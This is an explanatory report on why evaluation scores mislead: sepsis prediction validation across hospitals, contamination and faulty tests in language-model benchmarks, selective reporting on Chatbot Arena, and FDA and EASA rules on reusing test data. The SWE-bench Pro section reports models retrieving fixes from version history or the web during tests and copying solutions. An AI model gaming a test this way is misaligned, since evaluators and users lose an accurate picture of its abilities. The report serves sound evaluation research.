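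The AUC also depends on whether researchers score whole stays or individual predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the second version, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine system. Staff could not see its scores. When they used the highest score in each stay, or in the eight hours before sepsis for stays where it occurred, the AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed the scores hour by hour, the average AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse receiving repeated alerts would experience.

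### Possible causes of the shortfall

The first version's AUC at Michigan was between 0.13 and 0.20 lower than Epic had reported. Differences between patients probably contributed to the gap. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

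The mix of easy and difficult cases can have a large effect on the AUC. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy of the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. The AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Few of these patients had sepsis, and most were probably easy to tell apart from those who did. The rise in AUC at Michigan from 0.63 in the 2021 study to 0.82 in the 2026 study also exaggerates the improvement between versions, because only the later study included emergency visits without admission.

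The definition of sepsis also affects how accurate the model appears. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified cases by billing codes and dated their onset by when clinicians intervened. It quotes a member of the Michigan team as saying that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the two groups defined onset differently. When Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions to the same scores and patients, the AUC was 0.85 under a CDC definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.94 under the one used for hospital quality reporting. A similar difference of 0.09 could account for a good part of the shortfall at Michigan, although Dutta and colleagues used a different version of the model.

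Leakage through treatment data could have raised Epic's original figures if its test counted scores from after doctors had begun to act. Leakage alone does not explain why performance differed between hospitals, because doctors at any hospital order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis. A test at a new hospital can therefore miss leakage unless the researchers also move the cut-off for counting scores to before doctors begin to act.

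None of these studies offers evidence of test-set overfitting. They do not report how many candidate models Epic compared or how often it reused its test data, and they do not test the model on new patients from the three original health systems. Choosing among models by test score would probably have had little effect with so much data. If Epic held out a fifth of its encounters, about 80,000, and 5% of them involved sepsis, the standard error of an AUC of 0.8 would be about 0.0043. Choosing the best of 1,000 equally good models would then inflate the measured AUC by only about 0.014, even if their errors were independent. Repeated tuning in response to test scores could inflate it more, but an inflation of 0.13 would be about 30 standard errors.

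### Testing at other hospitals

Researchers perform an external validation by testing a finished model at an institution that supplied none of its development data. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), for example, tested Duke Health's sepsis model in the emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health, in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*. A developer with data from several hospitals can run a similar check before release, called leave-one-site-out validation. With three hospitals, it works as follows:

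1. Train and tune a model using only hospitals A and B, then test it on hospital C.
2. Start again with B and C and test on A, then with A and C and test on B.
3. Report all three scores, because an average can hide a hospital where the model fails.
4. Train the final model on all three hospitals and validate it externally at a fourth.

The first three steps test the training procedure, since each score comes from a different model. If the team uses these scores to choose between designs, the scores can become inflated like any other validation scores, which is one reason for the fourth step.

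A random split within one hospital cannot replace either check, because both parts of the data reflect the same patient population, doctors and local habits. Suppose doctors at hospital A order a lactate test for 70% of patients who will develop sepsis and 10% of those who will not. A model whose only input is whether a doctor ordered the test has an AUC of (1 + 0.70 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.80. At hospital B, doctors order the test for 95% of patients who will develop sepsis and 90% of the others, so the same model has an AUC of 0.525. Any random split of hospital A's data would give a score near 0.80, and more data from A would only make that estimate more precise.

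Random splits can also put the same patient in both the training and test sets. This would happen if a developer split data like that in the 2021 study by hospital stay, because the patients averaged 1.4 stays each. Splitting by patient prevents this, but both sets still reflect the same local habits.

The number of hospitals matters more than the number of patients for predicting performance at a new site. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, the 95% interval for the AUC at each of four health systems was about ±0.01 or less, but the standard deviation between the four AUCs was 0.046. If AUCs from different health systems follow a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for a fifth system would extend down to about 0.71, despite the study's 227,091 encounters.

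A hospital that supplies data for retraining becomes a development site, so its staff need to test the retrained model on later patients. Dutta and colleagues did this by training on patients from early 2023 and testing on patients from March to August 2024, with the scores hidden from staff. The hospital must also set its own alert threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. The AUC would have been the same, because it does not depend on the threshold.

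## Language-model benchmarks affected by contamination and selective reporting

A company that builds a component on a pretrained language model can rarely rule out contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. The model's developer usually trains it on text from the public internet, which may include published benchmarks and their answers, and customers seldom get to inspect that text. Michigan Medicine's researchers did not have this problem when they tested Epic's sepsis model, because they knew that none of their patients had supplied development data.

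Contamination can inflate a score even if nobody tunes anything. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of *p* on new questions and has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the test. If it always gets the memorised questions right, its expected score is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*,

which is *c*(1 − *p*) too high. A model with a true accuracy of 70% that has memorised a fifth of the test would score 76%. A longer test would not help if the same share of it had leaked.

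### A new set of arithmetic problems

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By mid-2024, the best models were scoring over 95% on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, investigated how much of such scores came from contamination. They work at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, which paid people to write a matching set called GSM1k:

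1. Annotators saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps, and wrote a new one of the same length without help from a language model.
2. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed.
3. After a further quality review, 1,375 of the original 2,108 problems remained.
4. The team dropped another 170 so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, leaving 1,205.

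Annotators asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, which is within the range expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems, but a trial this small could easily miss a 10% difference in difficulty. Many models scored about the same on both sets, which is better evidence that the sets are equally hard.

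| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 points |
| Math-Shepherd (a Mistral model trained for mathematics) | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 points |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 points |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 points |

For a model with about 75% accuracy, sampling error alone can produce a change of about 3.4 points. The largest drops are well beyond that, and almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The order of the models also changed, unlike on ImageNet, where new images lowered every score but left the order almost unchanged. Math-Shepherd was 2.4 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus on GSM8K and 7 points behind it on GSM1k, so a developer who chose between them by the public score would have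 chosen the wrong one.

The results also depend on the prompt. With different worked examples and a different answer format, the drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 to 2.3 points, while the drop for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5 points. Zhang and colleagues report that the general pattern across model families held, but conclusions about any single model are less reliable.

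To test whether memorisation caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to drop further, with a rank correlation of 0.36, but there were exceptions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but did not assign the questions an especially high probability. Llemma's scores hardly fell, although its developers had found a few GSM8K problems in its public training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest other causes as well, such as training on very similar problems or choosing the final version of a model by its benchmark score, which would be test-set overfitting.

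They suggest that the strongest models may show small drops either because these models reason well enough to solve the problems anyway or because their developers filtered the training data more carefully. They lean towards the first explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. By the formula above, a model with a true accuracy of 93% that had memorised a fifth of the test would score only 1.4 points too high, which is within sampling error. A small drop on GSM1k is therefore good evidence that the GSM8K score was about right, but not that the training data was clean.

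These results date from April to July 2024. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, and later models may train on it once it is public. More recent evidence comes from programming benchmarks.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair faults in real software. Each task gives the model a fault report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code as it stood before the repair. The model passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests, including those that came with the original repair. OpenAI released the 500-task set in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks and removed those they found faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

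One reason was contamination. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the original repair, and 15 turns to draw them out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI published examples instead of a count, so we do not know how many points contamination added to any model's score.

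The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that o3, one of its earlier models, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests rejected correct repairs that were not written in one particular way. One test, for example, required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

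Tests that reject correct repairs lower a model's score, while contamination raises it. Such tests also favour contaminated models, because a model that has memorised the original repair can pass a test that a competent programmer would fail. In one such task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. These account for 6.2 percentage points of a score on 500 tasks, though good guesses may explain some of the solutions.

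### The replacement was also faulty

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, partly because the same contamination check had found fewer and milder cases there. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of these tasks as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, five to each task, and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445.

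Some of the tests were too lenient, so an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers found that 65.9% of the tasks were not broken, and that overly lenient tests were the main fault in another 9.4%. A model that passed every task in both groups would score 75.3%. The best score was 5 points higher, so at least those 5 points must have come from tasks with overly strict tests or with incomplete or misleading descriptions. A model could have passed those tasks by guessing what the tests required or by having seen the answer.

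Models had also found answers during the test itself. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, the coding-tool company Cursor examined successful repairs by Claude Opus 4.8 and found that 63% had retrieved the fix from the project's version history or the web. When Cursor closed off these sources, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes made up about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. This account is second-hand, but The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that models copied solutions.

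| Fault | Effect on the score | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the training data | Raises it | The model reproduces answers it was never shown in the test, or does worse on new tasks |
| Answers within reach during the test | Raises it | Logs show the model looking them up, and the score falls when access is closed |
| Tests that accept incomplete answers | Raises it | Experts find errors in answers that passed |
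| Tests that reject correct answers | Lowers it, except for models that know the expected answer | Experts find nothing wrong with answers that failed |

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions to memorise. Visitors type their own, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators, LMArena (now called Arena), turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. On the usual scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

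1 / (1 + 10^((*s*_B − *s*_A)/400)),

where *s*_A and *s*_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points only 51.6%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed records of two million comparisons and found that some companies could test many unreleased variants under false names and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten. As with the best of 100 detectors, the highest of many noisy ratings will usually be too high. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

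The size of the effect is in dispute. Singh and colleagues give two figures for the gain in their simulation, about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 from twenty. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that an arbitrary choice of variance determines the result. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

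Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. This doesn't answer the objection to publishing only the higher rating, because with intervals of about ±21 points, the higher of two identical copies' ratings would on average be about 6 points too high.

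LMArena also argues that large gains must come from better models, and that a good benchmark should help developers find them. Results for a larger Cohere model partly support this. Two different versions scored 1059 and 1097, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, so choosing the higher one probably did select the version that voters preferred. However, voters may reward qualities that matter little elsewhere. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data, and raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefit on other tasks.

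LMArena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge, so the experiment does not show the same gain with human voters. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings, but a correlation across very different models doesn't guarantee that training for one benchmark will raise a model's score on the other.

### The version of Llama 4 that voters saw

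In April 2025, Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of its new Llama 4 Maverick had a rating of 1417 on the Arena, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Meta had released a different version to the public. LMArena responded that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (The Decoder, 2025). The published votes showed that the customised model gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

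Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. In January 2026, however, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 tracked at its release, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The episode still affected Meta's credibility a year later. Fortune (2026) recalled it when reporting the benchmark results for Meta's next model, and said that independent experts still had to confirm those results.

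Even a perfectly accurate rating of the experimental version would have been poor evidence about the version customers received. Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, requires developers to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can re-evaluate it.

Arena still lets developers test several variants privately, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, but it marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. If Arena pooled these with the earlier votes, a rating that was 11 points too high after 3,000 votes would still be about 6.6 points too high after another 2,000. Counting only the new votes would remove the excess. Neither method would reveal the scores of the variants the developer withdrew, an omission Willison criticised in the operators' first reply.

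### How far the remedies work

A private test set offers the best protection against contamination, provided its questions are newly written rather than copied from public sources. Testing a model on its developer's servers makes the set less private, because the developer receives the questions. Zhang and colleagues had to do this to test commercial models, so they held back a few problems in case the others leaked. Private sets are also harder to check. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes private evaluators as organisations that hide some or all of their evaluation process. Outside engineers were able to find the faulty SWE-bench tests only because OpenAI could show them the tasks, so the owner of a private set should pay for an independent review.

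Another approach is to use only questions written after the model's training ended. The exact questions cannot be in the training data, but they may be harder or easier than the older ones. Testing an older model on the same questions can help separate the effect of contamination from that of difficulty. Suppose a model trained on text up to June scores 80% on questions from the spring and 70% on questions from the autumn. An older model, trained before either set existed, scores 65% and 60%. The autumn questions therefore seem to be about 5 points harder, which leaves about 5 points of the newer model's drop that contamination might explain. The estimate is rough because a harder set may not lower both models' scores by the same amount. The new questions also give no protection against contamination when testing later models that trained on them.

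Rewriting old questions takes less work than writing new ones. A large fall in accuracy after a developer changes the wording or numbers suggests that the model had relied on the original text. Zhang and colleagues point out that new numbers only slightly vary the same problems and cover a tiny part of the possible range. A model that has memorised the steps for each GSM8K problem would therefore pass a test with new numbers but might still fail on a new kind of problem. The method is also difficult to apply to software repair tasks, where a small change can require different code and new tests.

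The developer of a language model can search the training data for passages that share long runs of words with a benchmark, but this works less well for paraphrases. Benchmark authors can also put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in every file so that developers can find and exclude those files. The string gives no protection if someone copies the questions without it or if the developer ignores it.

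People without access to the training data can only question the model to check for contamination, as OpenAI did. If the model reproduces an obscure repair exactly, that is strong evidence of contamination, but failing to reproduce one proves little, because another prompt might have succeeded. On SWE-bench Pro, no model reproduced a complete repair under questioning, yet models could still find the answers in the version history during the test. Evidence that a model has seen an answer also does not establish how much its score depended on it, as the Llemma result shows.

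### What a public score can support

OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can end up "misrepresenting safety cases". Consider a railway company that builds a component on a commercial language model to read drivers' fault reports and flag the urgent ones. It requires the component to flag at least 95% of urgent reports. The language model scores 96% on a public reading test, and the company cannot inspect its training data. The assurance argument can still use the public score in three ways:

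- It can state the result itself, if it names the exact version of the model and of the test, the prompt, the number of attempts and any tools the model could use.
- It can give the score as a reason for including the model in a shortlist, though not for preferring it to a rival a few points behind, since contamination may differ between the two.
- It can use a low score as a warning. Contamination normally raises scores, so a model that does badly on a public test probably lacks the ability, provided that experts have checked that the test accepts correct answers.

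The 96% score does not support the claim that the component flags 95% of urgent reports. Fault reports differ from the passages in a reading test, and the 1-point margin is smaller than many of the drops on GSM1k. To support that claim, the company needs verification data from its own operating domain, such as recent fault reports that have never appeared online and that experienced staff have labelled. It should freeze the model version and the prompt before scoring the complete component once.

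If the language model runs on the supplier's servers, testing it sends the test reports outside the company's control. A contract can forbid the supplier to train on them, but the assurance argument should then list the supplier's compliance as an assumption. If the supplier replaces the model, the company can avoid relying on that assumption by testing the new version on reports it has never sent out.

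## How the US medical-device regulator treats reused test data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discourages manufacturers from testing successive versions of a device on the same data, but it will consider reuse under certain conditions. Test data works best if a team uses it only once, but collecting new data for every update is expensive for a manufacturer that updates its product every few months. To test software that finds lung nodules, for example, the manufacturer has to establish which scans show a nodule and where it is. That may take a biopsy, a follow-up scan or the opinions of several radiologists. If one scan in 50 shows the disease, the manufacturer needs about 10,000 consecutive scans to collect 200 cases.

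The FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a research programme on this problem. Good test data takes so much work to collect that manufacturers want to reuse it for each update. But a model can overfit a test set that its developers use repeatedly, and the FDA warns that the results will then be too optimistic and the model will fail to generalise. Results can be too optimistic without the model failing to generalise, as happened in the Delft experiment.

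### Conditions for reuse

The FDA sets out its conditions in *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022). This guidance covers software that marks possible abnormalities, such as lung nodules or polyps in the colon, for a doctor to examine. The FDA recommends testing on data that is independent of the development data and kept apart from it, and prefers newly acquired cases for each new or modified algorithm. A manufacturer that wants to reuse cases should show that this doesn't bias the results unreasonably. The FDA recommends five controls:

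- Draw the test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time.
- Retire cases that come from outdated imaging equipment or methods.
- Set a "small, fixed limit" on the number of tests in which any case can appear.
- Keep the data behind a firewall, so that only the team responsible for regulatory testing has access and everyone else receives summary results at most.
- Log every use of the data, including who used it, the test conditions and the summary results.

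The FDA's companion guidance, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), covers studies of how well doctors perform with the software. It adds a sixth control, using new doctors for each study, because doctors can also become familiar with the test cases. If the manufacturer has not retrained the algorithm and is only testing a new way of marking the image, using new doctors may be enough to justify reusing the test cases.

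Drawing each test set at random from a larger database reduces the effect of anything the developers learned from an earlier test. Suppose the database holds 2,000 cases and each test uses 1,000. On average, half the cases in the second test will also have been in the first. If a change to the software raises the score on those earlier cases by 2 points but does not help on new ones, it will raise the second score by only about 1 point.

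The firewall resembles a practice in clinical trials, where people who might change the trial's design do not see the interim results. The firewall prevents an engineer from studying the failed cases one by one and fixing them, but it does not fully prevent overfitting, because summary results also reveal information about the test data. For example, the voting attack on Kaggle's leaderboard used only overall scores. A manufacturer therefore has to limit the number of tests and the detail of the results, as well as access to the images.

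The FDA also recommends an audit trail to show that no test cases leaked into the training data and that the developers froze the algorithm before the test. The audit trail should record how often the manufacturer used the same cases to test other algorithms, including tests whose results it never reported to the FDA. An assessor needs this record to correct a score for the number of models tried.

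Manufacturers that reuse cases should report performance separately for reused and new cases. The FDA acknowledges that the smaller groups will give less precise results, but expects the comparison to help reveal tuning. In the example above, the second test would include about 500 cases of each kind. If every case shows one nodule and the software finds 94% of the nodules, the two scores would have to differ by about 2.9 percentage points to exceed ordinary sampling error. The comparison could therefore reveal severe overfitting but would often miss an inflation of 1 or 2 points.

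Manufacturers usually bring these devices to market through a 510(k) submission, which must show that a device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The FDA recommends testing both devices on the same dataset if possible. This does not require reusing the old test set when the older device is the manufacturer's own previous version, because the manufacturer can run both versions on new cases.

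### Planned updates

Manufacturers of AI devices may need to adjust them repeatedly. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the modifications it intends to make and how it will assess them. It includes the plan in its submission so that the device can change within agreed limits while on the market. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), and issued a further version in August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens.

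Such a plan can account for repeated testing in advance by stating how many updates the manufacturer expects to test, which cases it will use and what the developers will learn from each result. However, if each score influences the next version, the models to be tested cannot all be listed in advance, even if the number of tests is fixed.

Updates also make it harder to track which model produced which result. A score of 94% is of little use if no one can identify the version that produced it, or check whether that version's training data included any of the test cases. Regulators from different countries harmonise their approaches through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). Its April 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, describes keeping training data and model versions traceable as part of a manufacturer's quality system.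 The draft also lists poor version control, inputs unlike the training data and changes to third-party general-purpose models among the risks that manufacturers should consider.

### Requirements and recommendations

The FDA's controls on reuse are recommendations, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA states that "should" in its guidance means suggested or recommended, but not required.

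Binding requirements come from legislation and federal regulations. Before manufacturers can sell new detection software covered by the guidance, the FDA must decide that it is substantially equivalent to an existing device. The regulations have more specific testing rules for a related class, medical image analysers, which includes software that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. As the FDA explains, the manufacturer must specify its test methods in advance, describe those methods and the datasets, and show that the device improves doctors' performance. The test data must also contain enough cases from important groups of patients to estimate performance in each group with a confidence interval. None of these rules limits how many times a test case can be used.

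The current editions of both radiology guidances date from September 2022 and made what the FDA called minor updates to earlier editions. The FDA still listed the clinical guidance as final in July 2026. A later notice at the front of the other guidance changes the recommended software documentation but not the advice on reuse. Neither guidance applies to software that only diagnoses a condition or prioritises patients for a doctor to see. The developer of a sepsis model could adopt the same controls, but the FDA did not write them for such models.

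In January 2025, the FDA published a draft with a much wider scope, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which would apply to AI-enabled devices of all kinds and has sections on data management and performance validation. It was still a draft in early October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year but made it a top priority for 2027. Until the FDA finalises the draft, a manufacturer should not cite it as the agency's settled position on independent test data. A manufacturer of radiology detection software can instead cite the FDA's final guidance on those devices.

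| Document | Status in October 2026 | Relevance to reused test data |
|---|---|---|
| Federal regulations on medical image analysers | Binding | Require test methods specified in advance and enough cases from important patient groups |
| Radiology detection guidances (2022) | Final, not binding | Recommend controls on reuse, an audit trail and separate results for reused cases |
| Guidance on change control plans (2025) | Final, not binding | Recommends describing modifications and their assessment in advance |
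| Guidance on AI-enabled device software (2025) | Draft | Would cover data management and validation for AI-enabled devices generally |
| IMDRF framework (2026) | Draft; not intended as regulation or guidance | Describes traceability of training data and model versions |

The FDA has not settled its approach to generative AI, which includes language models. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to evaluate devices that use it (FDA, 2026). According to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, the agency is considering benchmark tests before a device goes on sale and periodically afterwards. Using the same benchmark each time would create the risk of overfitting that the radiology controls try to prevent, and the benchmark's questions could also enter a model's training data.

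### Adding noise to the AUC

*Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms* (Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues, 2021) studies another way to protect a test set. It applies Thresholdout, the noise-adding method from Dwork and colleagues, to the AUC.

The AUC needs separate treatment because it compares every diseased patient with every healthy one. With *m* diseased and *n* healthy patients, each diseased patient appears in *n* of the *m* × *n* pairs, so replacing one can change the AUC by up to 1/*m*. In a test set of 100 diseased and 900 healthy patients, replacing one diseased patient can change the AUC by up to 1/100 but the accuracy by only 1/1,000. The AUC therefore needs more noise than the accuracy for the same protection.

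Gossmann and colleagues modified and retrained five types of machine-learning algorithm over several rounds, testing them on the same fairly small dataset each time. The FDA reports that the measured AUC rose substantially above the true AUC in the population the test data came from. With Thresholdout, the bias was smaller but the reported values were less certain.

An illustrative calculation, not taken from the experiment, shows how much this uncertainty could matter. For a true AUC of 0.85 and the test set described above, a standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.025, and so an interval of about ±0.05. If the method adds independent noise with the same standard deviation, the interval widens to about ±0.07. A manufacturer would then need twice as many patients to restore the original precision, assuming the noise shrinks along with the sampling error.

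*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) also covers the case of a developer who retrains a model after its release and tests the new versions on the same data. If the developer only needs to know whether each version meets a requirement, there is no need to report a noisy score.

### A reuse budget for one test pool

A hypothetical manufacturer's software must find at least 90% of lung nodules. The manufacturer has a pool of 2,000 independent patients, each with one confirmed nodule, and tests each update on 1,000 of them. It wants at most a 2.5% chance, over the whole series of updates, of approving any version whose true detection rate is below 90%. The numbers are invented, as the FDA does not prescribe a limit on this chance.

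At a true rate of 90%, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points. For a single update, a pass mark 1.96 standard errors above 90%, or 91.9%, is enough. With more updates, the pass mark depends on what the developers learn from each test. They always learn whether a version passed, because a failed update never reaches customers. If they learn nothing else, there are 2ᵏ − 1 possible models over *k* updates, as in the tree described earlier, and the pass mark has to allow for all of them. If they also learn each score to the nearest whole percentage, each test has up to 101 possible results and the tree grows much faster.

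| Updates tested | Pass mark if developers learn only pass or fail | Pass mark if they learn the score to the nearest percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94.3% |
| 5 | 93.0% | 95.9% |
| 10 | 93.9% | 98.7% |

A higher pass mark makes a good update more likely to fail. Suppose the manufacturer expects a true detection rate of 94% and wants an update with that rate to pass at least 90% of the time. If the developers saw only pass-or-fail results, it would pass about 91% of the time with a budget of five updates, less than 90% with six and about 58% with ten, so the pool supports five updates. If the developers saw the percentages, a budget of two would reduce the chance of passing to about 82%, so the pool would support only one.

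The manufacturer can combine this budget with the FDA's controls, for example by limiting each case to three tests and drawing the 1,000 cases for each test at random from those still below the limit. If no new cases arrive, about 750 will remain below the limit after the fifth test, too few for a sixth. The random draws provide some extra protection because the pass marks are set without allowing for them.

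The plan should also specify the following:

1. The developers freeze each version before the test, and every test counts towards the budget, including failures and versions that the manufacturer later abandons.
2. The assessment team sends the full results to the regulator but tells the developers only whether the version passed. If there is also a limit on false alarms, it does not reveal which requirement the version failed.
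3. The pool retires after five tests, or earlier if a developer sees results for individual cases or the scans no longer represent current equipment.
4. After retirement, the cases can become development data, and the next update needs a new pool.

The second rule may conflict with giving customers the information they need. The FDA considers it useful for a device's labelling to include performance figures broken down by features such as the size of the abnormality, but developers can read the labelling too. The manufacturer could avoid this leak by measuring the published figures on separate cases that it will not use to test later versions. If it publishes scores from the pool, it has to count them as feedback and set a higher pass mark or plan fewer updates.

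## Aviation's demand for a generalisation guarantee

The FDA's radiology guidance concentrates on how manufacturers handle test data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also wants applicants, the companies seeking approval for a system, to state in advance how much worse their model could perform in operation than in development, and then check that figure on test data. This figure is called a generalisation bound, and it holds only if the inputs in operation resemble the data used to derive it.

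### What EASA asks for

In a paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA called generalisation to unseen operational data the main challenge. The agency's answer is learning assurance, which adapts aviation's methods for assuring software development to components that learn from data. EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2, published in March 2024, sets out the details for machine-learning systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight, and several of its objectives concern generalisation.

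| Objective | Stage | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07 | Throughout data preparation | Verify that the data is complete, representative and correct, and that the test data is independent |
| LM-02 | Before training | State the performance it expects on training, validation and test data |
| LM-04 | Before training | Provide quantifiable generalisation bounds |
| LM-07 | During training | Balance the model's complexity against its sensitivity to the particular training data |
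| LM-09 | After training | Measure performance on the test data and pass the result to the safety assessment |
| LM-14 | After training | Check the bounds from LM-04 against the test data |

EASA writes *G* for the absolute size of the generalisation gap defined earlier, taking the expected error in operation as the true error. A bound then takes the form

P(*G* < ε) > 1 − δ,

where ε is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate and δ the probability that the bound fails. With a training error of 1%, ε = 2 points and δ = 5%, the applicant would claim an operational error below 3%. The 5% is the chance of having drawn an unlucky dataset. It does not mean that the system may exceed 3% on one flight in twenty.

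If the model then has an error rate of 1.8% on a large test set, the result is consistent with the claim, whereas a rate of 5% would refute it. However, LM-14 does little to discourage loose bounds. Almost any test result will satisfy a bound that allows a gap of 80 points, so the assessor also has to check whether the stated limit is low enough for the system's safety requirement.

Under LM-07, an applicant may prefer a simpler model with a higher training error if it still meets the performance requirements, because simpler models may generalise better and are easier to explain. Developers therefore have a recognised reason to reject the highest-scoring candidate. EASA also warns that changing the data or the training after a poor test result may invalidate the test set and require a new one, which is consistent with the penalty for adaptive reuse described earlier.

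A company that buys a ready-made model can rely on the supplier's documentation to meet objective LM-04. If the documentation is inadequate, the company has to meet the objective itself.

### Where the rules and the standard stand

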